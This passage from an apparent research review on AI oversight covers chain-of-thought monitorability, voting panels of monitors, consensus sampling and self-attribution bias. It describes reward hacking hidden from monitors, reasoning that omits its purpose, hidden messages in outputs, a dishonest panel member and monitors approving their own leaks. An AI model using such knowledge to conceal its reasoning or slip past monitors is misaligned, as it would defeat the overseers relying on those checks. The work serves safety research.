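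Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model to work out when a penalty has this effect. The reasoning is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that a model earns 10 points for passing a task's test and loses 10 if the monitor flags it for cheating. Cheating always passes the test. The monitor flags 90% of open cheating and 10% of hidden cheating, and hiding costs the model 1 point in extra effort. The average scores are then:

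| | Task the model solves 90% of the time | Task it solves 20% of the time | Impossible task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest work | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden cheating | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Without the penalty, open cheating would earn 10 points on every task, and training would favour it. With the penalty, honest work scores best on the easy task, as the developer wanted. On the other two tasks, hidden cheating scores best, even though the developer sees fewer flags. The monitor would have to flag more than 90% of hidden cheating on the impossible task to make it score worse than honest work. Hochberg similarly concludes that detection must be near-certain on unsolvable tasks if cheating and hiding it take little effort.

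Two alternatives look better in Hochberg's analysis because they do not always favour concealment. The developer can withdraw the reward that the cheating earned, or reward the model for honestly reporting that it can't solve the task. In the example, such a report would have to earn more than 8 points to beat hidden cheating, but the model might then also give up on tasks it could have solved.

OpenAI has committed not to apply this sort of pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, and repeated this commitment in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* in March 2026. However, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, which shows that the commitment is harder to keep than it sounds. The company investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.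 The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* thought the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

A permanent ban on training a model's reasoning might be a mistake. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, mentions process supervision, in which developers train a model on its steps as well as its result. Future research might show that this improves safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

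### Reasoning that tells the monitor less

Reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody penalises it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed tracking legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to arrive at the same output. In October 2025 several frontier models scored high on both. The researchers warned that they had measured only how models reason by default, and that this does not replace testing models that try to evade a monitor.

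OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done. In some tests OpenAI planted a hint and asked whether it had affected the answer. In others it asked which steps Astra had taken, or whether Astra's work had a particular property, such as reward hacking. The score combines the catch rate with the share of innocent cases the monitor lets through, so a monitor that flags everything earns no credit.

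Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. But at most lengths Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, even when monitors also saw the actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. On several tasks, the two models' reasoning was about equally revealing when Astra wrote as much as Sol. On some health questions, Astra's reasoning was still less revealing at the same length, because a planted opinion shifted its answers while the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as a normal reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. Astra's actions and answers alone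 revealed more than Sol's, partly because its answers acknowledged hints more often.

The experiments by Yang, Wu and colleagues also suggest that shorter reasoning is harder to monitor. They tried eight methods of shortening or lengthening Qwen3-4B's reasoning, and longer responses were associated with more frequent mention of the cue (a correlation of 0.63) and less undetected cue-following. This is thin evidence because it comes from one small model and only eight methods, but it is a reason for caution when developers shorten reasoning to save money.

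A model can write down less of its reasoning if it can solve harder problems without writing. AISI tested this ability with competition mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong student would need to solve it. In September, it estimated that Astra could solve 31-minute problems about half the time with no written working, compared with 3.6-minute problems for Sol. AISI cautioned that its estimate for Astra might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. By December, AISI's figure for Astra was about 40 minutes, compared with at most six for the earlier models it had tested, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

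Models have also gained more control over their reasoning. In March, OpenAI asked 13 models to follow instructions about how they reasoned, such as using only lowercase letters. They succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, which OpenAI took as good news because a model that can't control its reasoning will probably struggle to disguise it. Six months later, on traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra also got better at controlling its reasoning as training went on, whereas further reinforcement learning had made a small model in the March study much worse at it.

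The causes of Astra's increased control over its written reasoning are in dispute. OpenAI says it put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning and is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the increase. It found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models which predict text better after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

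*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline in monitorability but argues that it can't explain all of it. Extrapolating from the earlier trend, it estimates that Astra should handle problems of five to nine minutes without written working, but Astra handles problems of 31 minutes. One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design feature that lets a model work out more before it writes anything, although OpenAI believes its effect so far has been minimal. The extrapolation is rough, and some of the excess would disappear if Astra had already seen the test problems. If OpenAI is right that recurrent depth has had little effect, the outlook is worse, because developers could reverse a design decision more easily than they could give up making models more capable.

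The commentary also questions whether misbehaviour that requires written reasoning will always be visible in that reasoning. A model could write down the innocent parts of a plan and leave out its purpose. Similarly, someone plotting a revolution could keep useful notes in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as they list only train times and egg prices.

AISI's researchers predicted in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight would erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties it tracked had weakened, some faster than expected. Reasoning traces have still been very useful in real investigations. Rein's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) notes that agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs, and that current models still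 seem relatively bad at hiding what they did from human reviewers. The reliability of that evidence depends on the system that stores it, so Rein recommends protecting the software that records and displays transcripts as carefully as any other security-critical system.

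## What a vote among several monitors adds

A developer who doesn't trust one monitor's verdict can run several and count their votes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the central mathematical result about such votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why his result is too optimistic about groups of people, and most of its reasons apply to groups of models too.

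### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that n voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and that n is odd so that they cannot tie. Each voter is right with the same probability p. The voters are also independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that the majority is right is then:

P(n) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

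Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. In a group of three voters who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such voters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, if p is above one half, P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

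Adding two voters to a group of three can change the result only if the group was split two to one. The original majority is wrong by one vote in 9.6% of cases, and the new voters correct it if both are right, which happens 64% of the time. The original majority is right by one vote in 38.4% of cases, and the new voters overturn it only if both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The corrections add 6.1 percentage points to the group's accuracy and the new errors subtract 1.5, which accounts for the rise from 89.6% to 94.2%.

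By the same reasoning, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right if p is below one half. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

A monitor can be right about nearly all transcripts and still be wrong about most of those that contain misbehaviour. For example, if 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 30% of it and raises false alarms on 1% of innocent transcripts is right 98% of the time. But a majority vote among three such monitors, if their errors were independent, would catch only 21.6% of the misbehaviour, less than one monitor alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about courts, where the theorem requires each judge to be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

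### Any flag, a majority, or all

A majority is only one way of counting. Suppose that three independent monitors each catch 80% of misbehaviour with a 5% false-alarm rate, and that they read 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad:

| Rule for flagging a transcript | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Bad transcripts flagged | Innocent transcripts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 |
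| Any of the three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 99 | 1,412 |
| At least two | 89.6% | 0.7% | 90 | 72 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 51 | 1 |

A majority vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single monitor, and a developer could not reduce both by moving one monitor's threshold. About 55% of the majority's flags are right, compared with 14% for one monitor. Flagging whenever at least one monitor votes to flag makes sense where a miss would be very harmful and someone can check flags easily. Requiring a unanimous vote suits cases where a flag has drastic consequences, such as shutting down an agent in the middle of its work. The earlier example of three monitors in a row also requires all three to agree, but it uses less compute than a full vote.

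Requiring a unanimous vote to accept an output is the same as the "any flag" rule, because a single objection is enough to reject it. Ullah and Serwadda (2026) used this rule in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, where committees of models judged whether database queries written by other models were correct. The researchers took the six best of 15 open models, formed every possible committee of one to six members, and tested them on 492 queries whose results they had compared with those of human-written queries. Small committees of strong models let through fewer wrong queries and still passed many correct ones. Larger committees also rejected more correct queries, and the results depended considerably on which models were in the committee.

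A majority vote works poorly when most monitors miss most of the misbehaviour. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback that models had written on students' faulty programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges voted against it caught 30.9%, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

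If fourteen independent judges had each caught 25% of the invalid items, a majority would have voted against fewer than 4% of them. The real majority did much better, presumably because some mistakes were so obvious that most of the judges saw them. Some overlap between verdicts therefore helps a majority vote when the individual judges are weak. But even the better rule missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, and Jain and colleagues needed human-labelled examples to find out that four votes was the best threshold.

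The judges also left 9.7% of the items without a usable verdict, often because they returned the wrong format. Jain and colleagues used the votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and with the gaps left in, the majority's estimate was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the gaps cut the maximum error to 4.8 points. The repair hardly changed the results of the four-vote rule, which counts only votes against an item. The researchers got a better estimate than voting gave, within 1.2 points, by estimating each judge's error rates from a few labelled sets and correcting for them.

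### Votes that overlap

Condorcet's condition of independence is the hard one to meet. Voters can fail it without ever talking to each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anything that influences several voters at once will make their errors coincide, even if they vote in secret. Monitors typically read the same transcript under the same instructions, and their developers may have trained them on much of the same text.

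A formula from survey statistics shows how much this costs. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth only this many independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation, r, is 0 when two monitors err together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they err on exactly the same transcripts. Averaging n independent votes divides their random variation (their variance) by n, but averaging n correlated votes divides it only by the smaller number that the formula gives. Nine voters with r = 0.5 are worth 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 votes. Adding more voters can never raise the total above 1 ÷ r, which is two in this case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to nine language models, whose correlation of about 0.39 made them worth 2.18 votes.

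How often the panel is right depends on how the monitors' errors overlap, which the effective number does not capture. Suppose that in half of all cases something about the transcript leads every monitor to the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and that in the other half the monitors judge independently, each still right 80% of the time. The correlation is again 0.5. A large enough panel is practically always right in the independent half, but in the shared half it is right 80% of the time whatever its size. An unlimited panel is right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100% = 90% of the time, and nine monitors already reach 89%.

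Agreement also becomes much weaker evidence. If the nine monitors were independent, they would almost never all be wrong on the same case. With the shared verdicts, they are all wrong in 10% of cases, and about 18% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

The same assumption changes the comparison of voting rules. Each cell gives the catch rate followed by the false-alarm rate, in per cent, for three monitors like those in the previous table:

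| Rule | Independent monitors | One shared verdict in half of cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any of the three | 99.2 / 14.3 | 89.6 / 9.6 |
| At least two | 89.6 / 0.7 | 84.8 / 2.9 |
| All three | 51.2 / 0.01 | 65.6 / 2.5 |

Every voting rule performs more like a single monitor. The change is most serious for a developer who chose unanimity to have almost no false alarms, because there are now about 200 times as many of them.

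More recent jury theorems allow for this by assuming that voters are usually competent but that some evidence misleads most of those who see it. The accuracy of a very large group is then limited by how often the evidence is misleading. METR's case of the altered clock may be an example. If the agent's innocent-sounding comment misleads a typical monitor, adding more monitors of the same sort makes a miss more likely.

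Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 judging set-ups were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they did better than any one of them. Kohli's panel, by contrast, never clearly beat its best member.

Asking one model the same question several times is the easiest way to form a panel, but often the least useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models choose the better of two answers and repeated each question with some randomness in the output. For models of the Qwen3 family, errors on the repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth only 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Repeated votes could help MiniMax models a little more,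 because their errors correlated at 0.66 to 0.71. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026) found that panels of varied monitors detected misaligned actions better than panels of identical ones.

### Checkers that can send an answer back

Identical checkers can still be useful if their verdicts vary enough from one attempt to the next. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tests a system in which one model writes an answer and several copies of a checker vote on it. If too few approve, the first model writes new answers until one passes.

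Watts and Sokol ran two tests. In the first, on sycophancy, GPT-4o mini solved a maths problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up giving a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts. In the second, a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 was told not to reveal a password, and a trick message got it to reveal the password in 11 of 50 attempts. Watts and Sokol then added six checkers and ran each system until it had approved 1,000 answers. Failures fell from 62% to 15.6% in the maths test and from 22% to 3.2% in the password test. In the maths test, each approved answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

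Watts and Sokol state that an answer needed four approvals, but their formula gives the failure rates they predicted (15.5% and 2.2%) only if the threshold is three. With a threshold of four, it would give about 4% for the maths test. If the threshold was in fact three, these results come from a fairly lenient rule.

Checkers approve some bad answers much more often than others. Because these are the ones that get through, failures fall more slowly with spending than they would if all bad answers were equally easy to spot. In the maths test, the checkers approved good answers 73% of the time and bad ones 21% of the time. If every bad answer had the same 21% chance of approval, each tenfold drop in failures would cost an extra 3.8 times the price of an unchecked answer. When Watts and Sokol gave each sampled answer its own approval rate, the extra cost rose to 9.9 times that price in the maths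 test and 13.4 times in the password test.

The researchers prove that failures can become as rare as the developer likes, provided that some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. If a bad answer had the highest approval rate, stricter voting would end up selecting it. They admit that nobody can guarantee the condition holds when the number of possible answers is enormous. Their projection of one failure in a trillion, at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer, therefore goes far beyond what 1,000 trials on one problem could confirm. The method is also limited in practice because a developer can ask for a new answer but cannot undo what an agent has already done.

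### One dishonest member

Models can also write an answer together instead of voting. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studies groups in which three models draft replies, three more read the drafts and write improved versions, and a final model uses those to write the answer.

In one test, the group answered hard multiple-choice questions about a long passage that the final model never saw. Wolf and colleagues divided the passage among the six other models, which were arranged in two groups of three. They told these helpers the correct answer and asked them to argue for it without stating it outright. The final model was right 37.9% of the time without help and 92.8% of the time with six honest helpers. The researchers then instructed one helper in the second group to argue for a wrong answer and against the right one. With this one dishonest member out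 of seven, accuracy fell to 44.3%, which removed nearly all the benefit of the group.

This was the most severe case in the study. When every helper could read the whole passage and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the final answer, one dishonest helper reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. On a test of general questions, where another model compared the group's answers with GPT-4's, the group's win rate fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, just below what the final model achieves alone.

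A vote on flags limits the damage because each member contributes one verdict and nothing else. Take seven independent monitors that each catch 80% of misbehaviour, with a majority deciding. If one of them never flags anything, the panel's catch rate drops from 96.7% to 90.1%. The silent monitor makes a difference only when the others are closely divided. A dishonest helper in Wolf and colleagues' groups could do more, because its text went straight into the final model's input, where it could invent evidence and attack the other helpers' arguments. The voting rule matters too. If a flag requires unanimity, one silent monitor can block every flag, whereas under the "any flag" rule it can block none that another monitor raises. (A panel with several schemers is a harder problem.)

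Some of Wolf and colleagues' defences reintroduce a form of voting. They had the final model answer repeatedly, each time with a different subset of the helpers' texts, and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 44% to 61%. Sorting the texts into two clusters by meaning and discarding the smaller one worked better, raising accuracy to 82%. This method helps only if the honest helpers outnumber the dishonest ones and write similar things.

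A vote stops protecting against individual monitors' errors if the monitors see one another's opinions first. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six fairly small open models judge whether content was unsafe. When the models judged alone, they falsely flagged an average of 36.4% of harmless items. A majority of the six flagged 21.6%, compared with the 8.6% that independent errors would have produced. Hu and Qu then asked again after inserting a message in which six invented peers all gave the wrong label. This time the models flagged an average of 87.5% of harmless items, and the majority flagged all of them.

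The majority did worse than its average member because the message had made most of the models wrong more often than right, and Condorcet's theorem implies that voting then makes a group less accurate. Part of the increase in false alarms came from asking again, since the average model's false-alarm rate rose to 56.5% even when the invented peers abstained. The models were also much easier to push towards "unsafe" than towards "safe". When they had disagreed with their peers' label, they adopted it about 75% of the time if it was "unsafe", whether true or false, but only 17% of the time if it was "safe". The panel's miss rate therefore rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. It might be easier for a dishonest monitor to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms than to persuade other monitors to drop a flag, although larger models may react differently. A developer can prevent this influence in either direction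 by recording each monitor's vote before showing it anyone else's.

### Consensus sampling

A set of monitors can also decline to answer when its members disagree. Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández (2024), in *Herds of Dumb Models*, tried this with 128 small image classifiers, built and trained in different ways and sorted into eight groups. On 300 images of familiar kinds, each group misclassified between one and eight. When they accepted a label only if all eight groups agreed on it, they made no errors but labelled only 134 of the images.

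In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) apply a similar idea to harms that no monitor could find. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security hole in a long program, so that inspecting the output provably won't reveal it. Even a unanimous vote by monitors that the output is safe would then be no evidence that it is. Their method instead compares how likely different models were to produce the output.

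The developer gives the same request to k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The system picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates the probability that each of the k models would have given exactly that answer. It accepts the answer with this probability:

chance of acceptance = average of the s smallest probabilities ÷ average of all k probabilities

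If it rejects the answer, it draws another. After R rejected draws, it abstains.

Three models, two of them safe, might produce an ordinary answer with probabilities of 0.8%, 1% and 1.2%. The average of the two smallest is 0.9%, which is 90% of the average of all three (1%), so the system accepts the answer 90% of the time. If the unsafe model instead produces an answer with a hidden message, which it had a 3% chance of writing and each safe model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing, the chance of acceptance is about one in 10,000.

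The system's risk of giving an unsafe answer is provably at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance of drawing a given answer in one round is the average of the probabilities that the k models assign to it, and multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s smallest. That can't be more than the average for the s safest models, however the others behave, and running up to R rounds multiplies the risk by at most R. If the s safest models would each do harm once in a billion answers and R is 10, the system does harm at most once in 100 million. The developer does not have to define "unsafe", because the result holds for any set of answers.

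In a talk with the same title, Kalai explained why this suits rare harms better than ordinary misuse. If users can trick even the safer models into bad behaviour 5% of the time, multiplying that rate by 10 gives a guarantee of little value.

The drawback is that the system sometimes gives no answer. How often this happens depends on the safe models' overlap, meaning how much probability they place on the same answers. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the probability of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 12% for 20. But each extra round loosens the safety guarantee.

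Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image requests with three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none. It abstained on 37% of requests with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave its own picture a probability of 100%.

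Separately developed language models may overlap very little in the outputs they are likely to produce. Any particular long text is extremely improbable, and two safe models can easily be likely to use different wording, in which case the system would nearly always abstain. The method is more promising for short, tightly specified outputs such as a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision. It also requires access to the models' probabilities. Because the guarantee covers one request at a time, small leaks can add up over many requests. Kalai said in the talk that he did not know where the safe models would come from. If every model in the group would hide the same flaw in a program, consensus sampling would pass it on.

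## Shared mistakes and favouritism between models

Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before anyone used panels of language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some designers of safety-critical software favoured N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the output that most versions produce. The method works well only if the teams make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

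Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it had passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight versions failed together on some inputs.

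Some students made the same logical mistake without conferring. Others made different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem, so their programs failed on the same inputs. A majority vote among the versions could still be more reliable than a single version, but a designer could not work out how reliable by multiplying the individual failure rates.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in more than 350 language models. They used answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong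 and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so if two models both erred at random, they would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random errors. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

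Some of this overlap may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models, and a mistake in the answer key would make two good models appear wrong on the same question. The cause matters little to a developer who wants a second opinion, though, because a second monitor needs to avoid tempting mistakes in particular.

Choosing models from different companies reduced their agreement on wrong answers only modestly. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer to about 60% of the questions both got wrong, and coming from the same company added two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of such questions. On Hugging Face, a shared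 company added seven points and a shared base architecture added eight. One surprising pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

In the same study, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The ratings were used to simulate a labour market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of them may have been poor candidates, so the 20% is not an error rate. But the result shows that extra reviewers add little when they judge alike. This matters to a developer who flags a transcript whenever any monitor objects, because that developer is relying on some monitors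 to catch what others miss.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of likeness that also uses the questions that models get right. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

likeness = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options, they would by chance both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so their chance agreement is 52%. If their observed agreement is 76%, their likeness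 is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Independent models score 0, and identical, fully confident models score 1.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

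The two studies are not fully independent because both drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so Kim and colleagues' results on HELM are better confirmation. Both studies also measured models from early 2025 or before, and multiple-choice exams are very different from agent transcripts.

Evidence from 2026, including Kohli's panel of nine judges, suggests that the overlap persists. In a comparison of scientific peer reviews, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, while those of two human reviewers overlapped by 3%. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, from three different companies. Reviewers can also overlap because they noticed the same real flaw, so the 21% reflects the models' lack of variety and only partly their shared mistakes. The AI reviewers also raised problems that no human had mentioned, which is a reason to prefer a panel that includes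 both people and models.

### Judges that would have made the same mistake

Shared errors do particular damage when one model marks another's work. Suppose a judge that gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right marks a model that gets 60 right, using its own answers as the key. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong answer on about 5 of those 15, and the judge would give the model about 60 marks, which happens to be the correct total. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the 15, the rate on HELM, the judge would accept 9 wrong answers and give the model 64.

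Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Each judge also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions where it was mistaken. This underrating is a problem for using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues tested judges that had more freedom by removing the options from 8,707 exam questions and having nine models decide whether the written answers of 39 others were correct. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly rated the small Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B. It judged 71% of the Qwen model's answers and 67% of the Llama model's to be correct, but on the multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

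The scores that judges gave other models correlated with how similar those models were to the judge, at an average of 0.84 across all pairs. More accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was generally weaker for larger judges. The researchers caution that they have not proved that similarity causes the favouritism. To do so, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

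A developer may therefore do better with a less accurate monitor if it makes different mistakes. Here are invented counts for a monitored model that gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong. The first monitor misjudges 10 tasks, but six of them are among the monitored model's errors. The second misjudges 20 tasks, of which only four are:

| | Tasks misjudged | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
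| Strong monitor, similar mistakes | 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| Weaker monitor, different mistakes | 20 | 6 of 10 | 16 |

The weaker monitor catches more of the errors but raises four times as many false alarms. A developer comparing accuracy alone would have chosen the first monitor. To choose well, a developer has to measure how often each candidate fails on the cases where the monitored model fails, which requires labelled examples.

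### Favouring one's own writing

A model resembles itself more than any other model, so it is an especially doubtful judge of its own work. It tends to rate that work more highly, which researchers call self-preference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) traces the research on this tendency since 2024. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and they found a link between this self-recognition and self-preference.

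Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in the same year. They found that models gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning that the model assigned high probabilities to its words. A model can easily predict its own writing, so that writing would score well even if the model didn't know who wrote it. This explanation also fits the 2025 finding by Spiliopoulou and colleagues that the preference extends to text by other models from the same family.

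It is harder to say how much of the preference is a mistake, since a strong model may choose its own answer because the answer is better. Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used questions with checkable answers, and found that most of the harm from self-preference occurred where the model was wrong. Tsui and colleagues (2025) reported that models could correct an error in someone else's work but fail to correct the same error in their own. The second finding is more worrying for monitoring, because only the error's apparent author differs.

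### Monitors that review their own earlier turns

Khullar and colleagues isolated the effect of apparent authorship by keeping the action the same and changing where it appears in the conversation. For example, a developer may want to know whether a coding agent's change to a program is correct or safe. The developer can present the change in a new conversation as part of the user's request, but it is cheaper and simpler to ask the agent to rate the change in the original conversation. The agent can also write and rate the change in a single response.

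Models often rated the same action more favourably when it was presented as their own earlier work. The researchers call this self-attribution bias. They found it in all ten models they tested, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not in every combination of model and task.

One experiment had models rate fixes for real software bugs, where the project's own tests show whether a fix works. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen working fix above a broken one. It was 0.99 when models rated a fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when they rated one from their own previous turn, and 0.89 when they rated one in the same response that contained it. The models raised their ratings of broken fixes more than those of working ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The developer could have corrected for a uniform rise by moving the threshold.

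The effect on safety judgements was sometimes very large. The researchers planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code, then asked monitors whether the code should go into use. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when it appeared as the monitor's own work. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large shifts towards suspicion also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

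Telling the monitor who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues presented the code in a new conversation and said that either the monitor itself or another model had written it, average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. So a developer gains little by adding "another model wrote this" to the instructions. Letting the monitor reason more did not reliably help either.

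Developers could easily miss the bias in testing, because they usually test a monitor on a fixed set of transcripts, often from other models. Khullar and colleagues ran this kind of test by placing another model's fix in the monitor's earlier turn, as though the monitor had written it, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. The layout of the conversation was the same as before, so most of the bias seems to depend on the model having really produced the work. A developer who ran only this test would expect the monitor to be almost perfect, and would set a threshold that was too lenient for the monitor's own mistakes. However, in tests with phishing emails and fake security warnings, ratings shifted even though the monitor had not generated the actions.

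The tasks in these experiments were short. The bias could be weaker or stronger in an agent that has worked for hours, because it may have lost or summarised much of its earlier conversation. A developer can copy the transcript into a new conversation and ask for the rating there, which is easy enough to do without waiting for tests on longer tasks. The main drawback is extra computing time, because the monitor can't reuse the calculations the agent has already made on the same text.

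This bias also makes a model's leniency towards copies of itself weak evidence that it is scheming. A model that excuses its own dangerous actions looks as if it is covering for itself, but Khullar and colleagues think the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming. They compare the effect to the way people defend a decision because they have already made it.

### Protecting another model

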